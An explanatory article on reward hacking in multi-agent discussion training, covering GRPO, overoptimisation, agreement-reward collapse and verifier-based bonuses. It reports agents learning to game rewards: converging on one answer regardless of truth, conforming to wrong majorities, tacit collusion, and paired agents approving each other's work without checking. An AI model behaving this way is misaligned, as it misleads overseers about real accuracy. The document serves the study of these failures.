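# Reward hacking in multi-agent discussion training

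## What discussion training is and what it means to game its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behavior and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Discussion training applies this to conversations. Several agents, each a language model with its own instructions, exchange messages about a task, and the developer updates them using a reward computed from the exchange. The agents are often copies of one model that differ only in their prompts. The reward may depend on whether the agents end in agreement, whether their statements support one another, or whether a criticism persuades the judge (the model or person that does the scoring).

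Developers began training models for discussion partly because untrained discussion had given disappointing results. Park, Han and colleagues note in *MAPoRL* (2025) that extra turns of debate do not reliably improve the answers of models not trained to debate. In *MARTI* (2026), Zhang, Tian and colleagues compared debate with a plain majority vote at the same computing budget. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, untrained debate averaged 19.5% on three sets of maths problems, while a vote among four separate answers averaged 20.4%. Debate had a modest advantage only after reinforcement learning, averaging 32.1% compared with 30.0% for a vote among answers from a model trained alone.

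A training step in MAPoRL begins with each agent answering the question alone. In every later turn, each agent receives the question and all the answers so far, including its own, and writes a new answer. A separate verifier model estimates the probability that each answer is correct. An agent's reward for an answer combines the verifier's score for that answer with the verifier's scores for all the agents' later answers. An answer that leads the others to better answers therefore earns credit even if it was weak. The algorithm then updates all the agents together.

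In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead make the agents compete. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) One model acts as both the generator, which writes a solution to a maths problem, and the critic, which critiques that solution. A smaller model with fixed weights acts as the judge. It reads the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Both rewards are used to update the weights that the generator and critic share.

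### From reward to update

A *policy* is the model regarded as a rule for acting: given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Training changes those probabilities. Many of the systems in this field do so with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The algorithm samples a group of outputs from the policy for the same question, scores each one, and computes an *advantage* for each:

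A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference version of itself.

Suppose the group has sixteen outputs, the number *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used per question, and each earns either 1 or 0. If eight earn a 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful outputs get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. If only one earns a 1, the mean falls to about 0.06 and the standard deviation to about 0.24, so that output gets +3.9. Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions on which nearly every output earns the same reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If all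 sixteen outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), which trains one policy to take part in debates, filters out such questions.

In the basic version of this calculation, every word of an output receives the same advantage. When the output is a whole discussion, a careless remark in a high-reward discussion is therefore reinforced as much as the argument that settled the question. The update strengthens whatever the reward favours relative to the other samples in the group, so correct answers benefit only to the extent that the reward tracks correctness.

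### Proxy reward and true objective

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, such as correct answers or sound reasoning, and the *proxy reward* is the score that training optimises. The two can match very closely. For example, on maths problems with known answers, DeepSeek-R1's reward checked the final answer against the key. Its developers did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen such models gamed in large-scale training. Discussion training is most attractive where no answer key exists, since a developer with a key could reward correct answers directly. The proxy rewards in discussion training therefore tend to match the true objective less closely.

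Reward hacking, or gaming, occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true objective stalls or falls. The term implies no intent on the model's part. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) for what it earns under another. The pair is *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

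J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two rooms together, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is not hackable because no choice of rooms reverses the owner's ranking.

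Under this definition, Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Nearly every usable reward fails that test, so we learn little about a particular training run from the fact that its reward fails. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) raises this objection and proposes a narrower definition. The proxy must first be correlated with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. Hacking has then occurred if the policy that is best by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as J_r(π*) < J_r(π_ref), where r is the true reward and π* is the policy that maximises the proxy. The narrower definition suits an auditor who wants to know whether training did harm,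 but it excludes cases where the score keeps rising and the answers get no better, which a developer without an answer key would also want to know about.

A proxy can be accurate on held-out data and still fail when used as a reward for training. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on a million Sudoku grids to tell valid from invalid. They included 500 invalid grids mislabeled as valid, which were the only grids in the data that ended in the digit 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out examples. They then trained a small generator by reinforcement learning to complete grids, using the classifier's output as the reward. The average reward rose above 0.8 and around 85% of the generator's grids came to end in 7, while the share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout. A generator trained only to imitate the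 examples labeled valid, including the mislabeled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. Only one example in two thousand was mislabeled, but the reinforcement-learning generator could raise its reward by producing far more grids that ended in 7.

### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a way to measure how far a proxy reward can be optimised before the results get worse. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity needed, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of the human and labelled pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models on these labels, then optimised GPT-3-era language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and declined, while the proxy score kept climbing.

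For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. A little calculus puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain has vanished altogether at e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. The fit breaks down very close to the start, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and the gold model is itself only a stand-in for people.

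Later work has refined this result while keeping its main features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the proxy. In their account, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Beyond a certain divergence, allowing more produces no further gain unless the proxy has more data behind it.

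The curve also appears with a current judge and real answer keys. As a baseline, Kenton and colleagues trained their generator without a critic, using the keys only to measure the result. Its accuracy rose from just under 67% to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. Over the same period, the judge's verdicts became less reliable indicators of which answers were right. All these curves come from training a single model against a scorer. They give good reason to expect the same shape when a discussion is scored, but the constants, and therefore the position of the peak, could be quite different.

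### Three explanations for one transcript

For example, a policy answering a question alone might give the wrong answer X 45% of the time, the right answer Y 35% and the wrong answer Z 20%. Three copies of this policy then discuss the question. One starts with Y and two with X, and after two rounds all three give X.

Training may have produced this ending. If the reward favoured agreement, discussions earned more reward when the dissenting agent gave way than when it held firm, and hundreds of updates made giving way more likely. In that case, giving way is gaming in the strict sense, because the reward caused it.

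The model may also have behaved this way before discussion training. Researchers can measure conformity in models that have not had this training. An agent conforms when it changes its answer because others gave a different one, without regard to their reasons. If a developer wrongly blames the reward for this habit, changing the reward may not remove it.

The agents may instead have made the same honest mistake. Copies of one model share training data and blind spots, so the agent that began with Y may have read an argument for X, examined it, and found it convincing for the same reason the other two did. In that case, the policy is bad at this question, and neither deference nor the reward caused the error.

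The transcript reads much the same in each case because an agent that gives way usually writes a plausible reason for doing so. Telling the explanations apart requires evidence from outside the transcript, in particular how the model handled the same discussion before training and how an agent responds to the argument for X when it cannot see how many others hold it. The causes also combine. GRPO can only strengthen outputs that the policy already produces occasionally, so if a model has some tendency to conform before training, an agreement reward can amplify it from the first step. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, saw this dependence in small language models they trained to set prices. The models learned behavior that their training partners rewarded, but only if the models readily tried it.

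### Joint gaming without an arrangement

When several agents all profit from a flaw in the reward, they may appear to be colluding. Economists have long distinguished explicit from tacit collusion, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the distinction to AI agents. Collusion is explicit when the agents communicate openly about their strategy, and tacit when they converge on one only by observing and adapting to each other's actions. The standard demonstration of tacit collusion is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which simple learning algorithms set prices against one another in a simulated market. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They kept the price high by punishing any rival that cut it and then gradually returning to cooperation.

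The result does not transfer directly to language models. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports that policy gradient training, the family that includes GRPO, never produced tacit collusion on its own in any configuration tried, even in a toy market where the older algorithm did. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, small models trained against copies of themselves settled near the competitive price and ignored what the other copy did. Models trained against a partner that copied their last price, and some of those trained against a partner that undercut them, later earned the same cartel-level profits when paired with themselves. Only those trained against the undercutting partner responded to a price cut by cutting their own price, so profits alone could not show which pairs were enforcing the high price.

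Agents in discussion training can sustain a shared reward hack more easily than firms in a market can sustain a cartel. A cartel needs punishment because each member gains by cheating on the others. If the reward depends on everyone agreeing, an agent that disagrees loses its own reward too, so the hack can last without enforcement. Agents that are copies of one policy also don't have to adapt to each other, because a single update changes them all. This argument is inferred from the incentives and covers only rewards that the agents can raise together. It does not apply to the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, where the judge's votes always add up to one, so the generator and the critic cannot both gain from the same error.

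A shared bad habit can also form or spread without any training update. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes paired agents, running on the same model, that drift into approving each other's work without checking it. Each agent responds to feedback that builds up in its own memory. The agents are not instructed to do this and need not intend to deceive. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that gaming learned by small open models in training spread through the agents' shared code and memory to stronger models that had not had that training.

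## Choosing what the discussion is rewarded for

A developer can reward a discussion for a correct final answer, agreement between the agents, statements that support one another, criticism that changes a judgement, or the effect of one agent's messages on the others. The table below compares these options. The last column gives the easiest behaviour that would earn a high reward for each, which training may produce if nothing else prevents it.

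| Reward for | What the developer needs | When it is useful | Cheapest behaviour that maximises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | An answer key, a set of tests, or a verifier trained on questions with known answers | Someone can check the answers | With a key: reach the right answer by any route, including a guess. With a trained verifier: write answers that it overrates |
| Agreement | Answers in a form that a program can compare | There is no key, and separate attempts tend to make different mistakes | Always give the same answer |
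| Coherence | A model that detects support and contradiction between statements | The question calls for a long argument with no single answer to compare | Repeat or paraphrase earlier statements and add nothing that could conflict with them |
| Effect of criticism | A judge's verdict with and without the criticism, or a score for the revised work | Finding a mistake is easier than solving the problem | Raise a confident, generic objection to everything |
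| Influence on other agents | The other agents' answers before and after a message, and usually a score for those answers | A partial or mistaken idea may help others reach a solution | Push any answer that others will adopt, or take credit for corrections they would have made anyway |

The rewards that need the least outside information are the easiest to game. Agreement and coherence scores depend only on what the agents write, so the agents fully control them. Three agents that answer "12" to every question agree perfectly, and training on agreement alone can collapse into a policy like this. With an answer key, the agents must produce the correct answer to get the reward, although they can still reach it through bad reasoning.

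A correctness reward can teach more than problem-solving. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) reward a group of agents for collectively reaching correct answers, to teach each model when to rely on its own knowledge, when to trust a tool and when to hedge. They expect these habits to emerge because they are necessary for the group to succeed. A shared reward also makes free-riding possible.

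Developers can combine several rewards. *CoRe* (2026) trains multiple models to reason together and rewards them for correct answers, for reasoning that overlaps less with that of their peers, and for rescuing questions on which the peers disagree. The reward for less overlap discourages the models from repeating one another. But on its own it would favour reasoning that is different for no good reason, so the correctness reward has to be strong enough to limit this.

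Influence is the hardest of the five to define. An agent rewarded whenever others change their answers has an incentive to persuade them, whether or not its own answer is right. A developer can correct this by rewarding only changes that improve an answer, but then needs a way to identify them. MAPoRL, the method of Park and colleagues, uses its trained verifier to do this.

### A verifier that scores every turn

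In MAPoRL, the reward for agent *a*'s answer at turn *t* is

R(t, a) = [V(t, a) + Σ γ^(t′−t) · V̄(t′)] / Σ γ^(t′−t)

V(t, a) is the verifier's score for the answer, and V̄(t′) is its average score for all the agents' answers at a later turn t′. The sum in the numerator covers the turns after *t*, and the sum in the denominator runs from *t* to the last turn. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later turns count. Park and colleagues define the reward as the expected value of this quantity, because the other agents' replies vary between samples.

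For example, suppose an agent opens a three-turn discussion with a poor answer that the verifier scores at 0.2. The agents' answers then average 0.7 in the second turn and 0.9 in the third. If γ is 1, the opening answer earns (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.6. If γ is 0.5, it earns about 0.44, and if γ is 0, it earns only its own score of 0.2. An answer in the last turn has no later answers after it, so its reward is just its own verifier score. An agent therefore gains nothing by matching the others then, unless the verifier scores their answer higher than its own.

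Park and colleagues use a simple game to explain why agents should train together. In each turn, an agent either contributes an exploratory idea or answers independently by a conventional method. Exploring is less likely to be right immediately, but enough contributions lead to a near-certain solution. Write R_col for the immediate reward for contributing, R_ind for the higher immediate reward for working independently, and R_syn for the reward once the joint effort succeeds. In the simplest version of the game, an agent facing a partner with a fixed strategy should contribute if

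(R_syn − R_ind) · π ≥ R_ind − R_col,

where π is the probability that the partner contributes. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.3 for success, independence and contribution, the agent should contribute only if its partner does so at least 75% of the time. In longer simulations of 10 and 20 turns, an agent optimised against a partner that contributed 50% to 70% of the time tended to avoid contributing. Two agents that adapted to each other contributed much more often. The simulations involved no language models, so they illustrate the incentive without showing how strongly it acts on real discussions.

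### Bonuses for revising and persuading

Park and colleagues also tested two sets of bonuses. The α bonuses depend on how an agent revises its answer from one turn to the next and on the other agents' majority answer before the revision.

| Agent's answer changes from | Majority beforehand | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | Right | −α₁ |
| Right to wrong | Wrong | −α₀ |
| Wrong to right | Wrong | +α₀ |
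| Wrong to right | Right | +α₁ |

The β bonuses depend on how the majority changes, and on what the agent itself had answered beforehand.

| Majority changes from | Agent's answer beforehand | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | Right | −β₁ |
| Right to wrong | Wrong | −β₀ |
| Wrong to right | Wrong | +β₀ |
| Wrong to right | Right | +β₁ |

An agent may have the right answer, Y, while two others have the wrong answer, X. If it switches to X, it loses α₀ and gets a lower score from an accurate verifier. If it keeps Y and the others switch to Y, it earns β₁. If it joins them on X and the majority stays there, it earns no β bonus. Neither set of bonuses therefore rewards agreeing with a wrong majority, provided the group stays wrong.

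The β bonuses are less protective if the group recovers. An agent that shared the majority's mistake earns β₀ when the majority corrects itself, even if the agent did nothing to cause the correction. Park and colleagues included this bonus because a wrong answer can contain something useful. In one test they set β₀ to 2 and β₁ to 0, so after a recovery only the agents that had been wrong earned a bonus. In a group that usually corrects itself, this gives an agent some incentive to be wrong at first. The verifier's low score for the wrong answer counteracts that incentive, so the net incentive depends on the relative sizes of the score and the bonus.

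### What training changed

Park and colleagues ran their main experiments on Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They used school maths word problems from GSM8K and problems from ANLI, in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another. They trained two agents together in three-turn discussions, then tested with three agents. In the main comparison, they trained only the second and third turns, so that it would measure skill in discussion more than knowledge of the task.

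On GSM8K, discussion between untrained agents produced a net gain of 1.15 percentage points in the second turn and a net loss of 4.95 in the third. (The net figure is the share of answers that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong.) The trained agents gained 12.03 points in the second turn and 1.20 in the third. Almost all their benefit came from the first exchange of answers, and in the third turn they mainly avoided the losses that untrained agents suffered.

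The training could have improved the agents' maths without improving their use of discussion. To check this, Park and colleagues gave the models the questions without any discussion. The original model answered 60.9% of the GSM8K questions correctly, while the models trained for the second and third turns answered 60.4% and 61.1%. This test is imperfect, since those models had trained on prompts that included other agents' answers. Training on one task and testing on another provides stronger evidence. Agents trained only on ANLI improved from 67.7% to 72.0% over three turns of discussing GSM8K problems, while untrained agents fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. The ANLI training included no maths problems, so the agents must have learned something more general about using each other's answers.

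Imitating good discussions, by contrast, lowered the model's score. Park and colleagues generated 12,800 discussions with untrained models and selected the best 1,280, keeping only those with a correct final vote. A model fine-tuned to imitate them scored 57.8% after two turns and 52.5% after three, both about 11 points below the untrained model.

The extra bonuses added little to the basic reward. The clearest effect came from α₁, which rewards an agent for accepting a correct majority answer. When Park and colleagues raised it from 0 to 2, the net share of answers corrected in that situation rose from 17.57% to 19.24%. α₀ rewards an agent for departing from a wrong majority, so it is the bonus aimed most directly at reducing conformity. They report a 2.57% relative improvement from α₀, but their published proportions give 6.81% before and 6.78% after, which is no improvement.

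The β results are harder to interpret because the headings of two summary columns appear to be swapped. Park and colleagues report a 17.2% relative improvement from β₀, but the underlying proportions give about 12%, and the absolute change is only 0.28 percentage points. With β₁, the bonus for persuading others of a correct answer, the published differences change by at most a tenth of a point. They describe the improvement in runs with three turns and all four bonuses as relatively modest.

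All of these incentives depend on a verifier, human or automated, that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the verifier gives the wrong answer X a score of 0.8 and the right answer Y only 0.6. An agent that switches from Y to X in the last turn raises its reward by 0.2. The agent that first proposed X also earns credit for every later answer that copies it, so one error by the verifier can reward the whole group for agreeing on the wrong answer.

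Park and colleagues took some precautions against this. They trained the verifier and the agents on separate questions, to keep the agents from overfitting to the verifier, and included a KL penalty. They also measured the final results against answer keys, so the reported accuracy gains do not depend on the verifier's scores. But they trained the GSM8K verifier on 7,463 questions with known answers, and a developer working on questions that nobody can answer reliably would have no such data.

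### Leaving agreement out of the reward

Even when the developer wants agreement, as when a group has to settle on a plan, it may be better not to reward it during training. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, trained agents on correctness alone and used agreement only in evaluation because they were concerned about reward hacking. In preliminary runs, they found that rewarding consensus often made the agents less accurate. They report this in a footnote without figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

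One of their tasks is the Wason selection test, in which a group decides which cards to turn over to test a rule. The cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The group should turn over U and 9. A partner might suggest turning over 8 as well, which sounds reasonable, but nothing on the back of the 8 can break the rule. An agent rewarded for consensus would still benefit from accepting the suggestion. In a version of the task without free conversation, Nath and Krishnaswamy instead gave an agent 1 point for supporting part of the correct solution, −1 for supporting a wrong choice, and 0.5 for justified uncertainty.

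They also penalised agents for depending too readily on a partner's suggestion. The method compares the probability that the model assigns to its response in the original conversation with the probability it assigns when the conversation includes a statement that the suggestion will not improve the agent's performance. The larger the difference, the larger the penalty. An agent can avoid the penalty entirely by ignoring its partners, so the penalty's weight matters. In tests on the card task, a weight of 0.2 worked best. At 0.01 the agents were poor at telling helpful suggestions from misleading ones, and at 1.0 they put consistency ahead of solving the task.

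With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method reached a final accuracy of 0.88 on the card task, compared with 0.81 for ordinary reinforcement learning. In a second task, groups worked out the weights of coloured blocks. The score was the share of correct statements multiplied by the number of statements the group held in common, so groups gained little by agreeing on false statements. The new method scored 14.06 and ordinary reinforcement learning 7.37. Agents can therefore reach more well-founded agreement without being rewarded for agreeing. However, the comparison attributes the improvement to the penalty and doesn't show how much excluding consensus from the reward mattered.

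### Scoring the result and training the conversation

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) instead required agreement before a discussion could earn any reward. They gave two copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model, conflicting priorities and had them discuss a dilemma, such as which of two critical patients should receive the last ventilator. At each training step, one copy was trained while the other stayed fixed. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the two had agreed on a concrete plan. If they had, the copy being trained wrote a final text explaining the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5. If they had not agreed after seven turns, the discussion received 0.

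The score depends only on the final text, but the training update applies to the words of the dialogue before it. Anantaprayoon and colleagues wanted to improve the negotiation, and regarded writing the final text as a simpler task of summarising. Training therefore doesn't directly reinforce a polished summary. However, a thoughtful dialogue and one in which a side gives in quickly still receive the same reward if they lead to equally good summaries.

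Scoring failure as 0 also strongly rewards agreement, since even an agreed plan that scores only 1 earns more than an honest impasse. Suppose seven of the eight discussions in a GRPO group end in agreement and score 4, while the eighth fails. The failed discussion receives an advantage of about −2.65, and the others receive about +0.38 each. The update strongly discourages whatever the agents said in the failed discussion, even if they had identified a real conflict that no available plan could resolve.

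During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, judged which model's final text resolved the conflict better. With random sampling, it preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 63.0% of the comparisons where its verdict did not depend on the order of presentation. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise. The preference for the trained model's texts suggests that the plans did not get worse, but it does not show whether the agents had worked through their differences or had learned to drop them. The developers had also removed the KL penalty to allow more exploration.

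### Making disagreement part of the task

A developer can also choose tasks on which early agreement is unlikely to succeed. In *Collaborative Reasoner*, Ni, Desai and colleagues (2025) built a set of such tasks in coding, maths, science and social reasoning. To do well, agents must disagree with incorrect solutions, convince their partners of a correct one, and agree on a final answer. Existing models performed badly in these conversations, even on problems they could solve alone. Ni and colleagues attribute this to undesirable social behaviours, which they traced to the models' post-training in an earlier version of the work.

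To train better collaborators, Ni and colleagues generated conversations between models and selected turns in which an agent convinced its partner of the correct solution. They used these turns for supervised and preference fine-tuning, which trains a model on chosen examples and on comparisons between better and worse ones. MAPoRL uses reinforcement learning instead, but in both cases the designers must choose which behaviour to favour. In the conference version, Ni and colleagues report improvements of up to 16.7 percentage points over the same base model fine-tuned to reason on its own. Human evaluators also found that the trained models disagreed more effectively.

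Selecting persuasive turns only when they lead to the correct answer removes the most obvious reward for misleading a partner. The arguments in those turns may still be unsound, because a partner may accept a correct answer for a bad reason. A model may also use the persuasive style it learns from these examples in conversations where it is wrong.

A forum comment proposed generalising this idea by rewarding a model for how well it contributes to a group discussion of a reasoning problem. The aim was to train the reasoning process instead of rewarding only the outcome. This would suit questions without an answer key, where the selection rule in *Collaborative Reasoner* cannot work. But a developer would still have to define a good contribution and find a judge that can recognise one. If the judge rewards fluent or agreeable messages, the agents can learn to produce those without helping the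 group reason.

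## Rewarding agreement: why the most common answer wins, right or wrong

Agreement is an attractive reward because agreement between independent observers is evidence that they are right. In a simple game, the right answer is either A or B, with equal probability. Two agents each receive a private, independent clue that points to the right answer with probability 0.7. They answer without communicating, and each earns 1 if the answers match and 0 if they differ. If both report their clues honestly, they match when both clues are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which is 58% of the time. Honest answers that match are right about 84% of the time (0.49/0.58), compared with 70% for either agent alone.

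If both agents always answer A, they match every time, so their average reward rises from 0.58 to 1. Their accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, and a match now gives no evidence of which answer is right.

Honest reporting is stable only while the partner is nearly honest too. An agent whose clue points to B, facing an honest partner, has a 58% chance of a match if it reports B and a 42% chance if it reports A. Suppose the partner instead ignores its clue and answers A in a fraction q of games. The chance of a match is then 0.58(1 − q) for reporting B and q + 0.42(1 − q) for reporting A. Reporting A is the better choice once q exceeds about 14%, so even a fairly weak habit of defaulting to A makes defaulting the best reply. If the agents are copies of one policy, an update that strengthens the habit strengthens it in both. Some scoring rules fix this by rewarding only agreement that depends on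 the clues.

### How one answer takes over

A similar calculation shows what happens inside a single policy. Suppose the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample from the same policy matches it. An answer that the policy gives with probability p_i then earns p_i on average, and the policy's average reward is S, the sum of the squared probabilities. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, treat training on one question as a continuous process. Under natural policy gradient, an idealised form of reinforcement learning that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's answers, their equations give

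dp_i/dt = p_i(p_i − S).

An answer gains probability if p_i is above S and loses it if p_i is below S, whether or not the answer is correct.

For the earlier example policy, which gives the wrong answer X more often than the right answer Y, S is 0.2025 + 0.1225 + 0.04 = 0.365.

| Answer | Probability p | p − S | Change per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (wrong) | 0.45 | +0.085 | +0.038 |
| Y (right) | 0.35 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
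| Z (wrong) | 0.20 | −0.165 | −0.033 |

At first, X grows mostly at the expense of Z, and Y's share barely changes. The numerical solution shows Y's decline accelerating. After five units of time, X has a share of about 84% and Y about 13%, and the average reward has roughly doubled to 0.72. In the limit, X's share approaches 100%, the average reward approaches 1 and accuracy approaches zero.

Under this equation, the logarithm of the ratio between any two answers' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between those probabilities, so the more probable answer pulls further ahead. If Y had started with 45% and X with 35%, Y would have risen to 100%. An agreement reward therefore improves the policy on questions where its most common answer is right and makes it worse on the others.

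Accuracy can also rise before it falls. If X starts at 43%, Y at 37% and Z at 20%, S is about 0.362, so Y is slightly above it and grows while Z shrinks. As X grows, S rises past Y, and Y then declines towards zero. A developer who checked accuracy only early in training would see an improvement on a question that the policy will end up getting wrong.

The usual form of this reward is the majority vote. The algorithm samples a group of answers and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common one and 0 to the rest. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical analysis that this reward also strengthens whatever answer the policy already prefers, right or wrong. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 responses, of which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 give the right answer and four give other wrong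 answers. The majority vote rewards the 18. In GRPO, each of them gets an advantage of +0.88 and each correct response gets −1.13, so the update discourages the right answer.

### What exploration can and cannot save

A common response to collapse is to add exploration, meaning a term in the reward or the loss that keeps the policy spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang asked how strong it has to be. In the simplest case, the term pulls every answer towards an equal share. With n possible answers and a pull of strength c, the equation becomes

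dp_i/dt = p_i(p_i − S) + c(1/n − p_i).

To find where this process can settle, suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate of change to zero gives c = M(1 − M) · n/(n − 1). The right-hand side peaks at n/(4(n − 1)) when M = 1/2. If c is above that value, no answer can keep a lead and the policy drifts to equal shares. If c is below 1/n, equal shares are unstable, and almost every starting policy settles on whichever answer was most common at the start. Between the two thresholds, both outcomes are stable, and the starting policy determines which one is reached. For ten possible answers, the thresholds are 0.1 and about 0.28.

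Starting early reduces the pull needed to stop the leading answer from taking over. With ten answers, the pull needed is about 0.18 when the leading answer has 20% of the probability and the others have equal shares. Once the leading answer has half the probability, the pull has to exceed 0.28.

In the running example, where n is 3, the thresholds are 0.333 and 0.375. With c at 0.2, the policy still commits to X, which settles at about 84%, while Y and Z end up with about 8% each. Y, the right answer, has lost the lead over Z that it had before training. With c at 0.4, all three end up with a third. The pull keeps Y available to someone who can recognise it, but doesn't help the policy choose it.

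Developers more often use a bonus for rare answers, and its effect depends on where it enters the update. Suppose the policy has nearly collapsed, so that G − 1 of the G answers in a group are the same and one is different. The vote gives the common answer 1 and the rare answer 0. If the bonus is a coefficient times −log of an answer's share of the group, the rare answer's bonus is larger by the coefficient times log(G − 1). The rare answer then has the higher total if the coefficient exceeds 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of eight.

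That calculation assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. When nearly all the answers agree, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies the bonus. A bonus added after the division isn't magnified, so it has to be about two to three times as large. In this model, raising the sampling temperature, another common remedy, changes how fast the collapse happens but not whether it does.

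Hwang and Hwang tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, on 128 problems chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed if, after 200 steps, one answer made up at least 95% of the samples that contained an answer. They excluded problems that were already close to that threshold at the start. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems collapsed, depending on the random seed. Adding a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before the division kept the share below 2%, but when they added it after the division, 62% to 77% collapsed.

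With the bonus, a single sample was right 36.5% of the time (pass@1), compared with 48.1% for training without the bonus and 35.4% before training. But the share of problems with at least one right answer among 32 samples (pass@32) was higher with the bonus, at 71.0% compared with 56.1% without it. When a separate reward model chose the best of 32 samples, the untrained model was the most accurate at 60.3%, followed by 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. Training on agreement, with or without the bonus, may therefore reduce accuracy for a developer who has a good way of selecting among answers.

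An exploration term that treats all answers alike cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one. Suppose the wrong answer X starts out more probable than the right answer Y, and Y later catches up. Once their probabilities are equal, a symmetric update changes both by the same amount, so they stay equal. The same reasoning applied backwards in time implies that they were always equal, which contradicts X having started ahead. The order of the answers therefore never changes. Correcting the majority requires something that distinguishes answers by more than their frequency, such as a verifier. However, this proof considers one question in isolation, while real models use the same parameters for every question.

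### Gains followed by collapse

Training runs with real models often begin well. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over 32 answers per question. With two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on separate competition problems was about double the original model's and about the same as when trained on the true answers. With the hardest set, DAPO, accuracy at first climbed as fast as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell steeply.

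The reward and the policy's divergence from the original model both jumped at the same time as the fall. Shafayat and colleagues read outputs from after the collapse and found an almost random string of tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This is the "always answer A" strategy from the matching game. It earns the highest possible reward, and on hard questions it may also be easier to learn than the mathematics.

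*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-3B trained on majority votes over science questions. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards a single output. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of such a shortcut, in which a model answers 0 to every maths problem and can be rewarded because its answers agree. Counting the final answers across questions would reveal this policy immediately.

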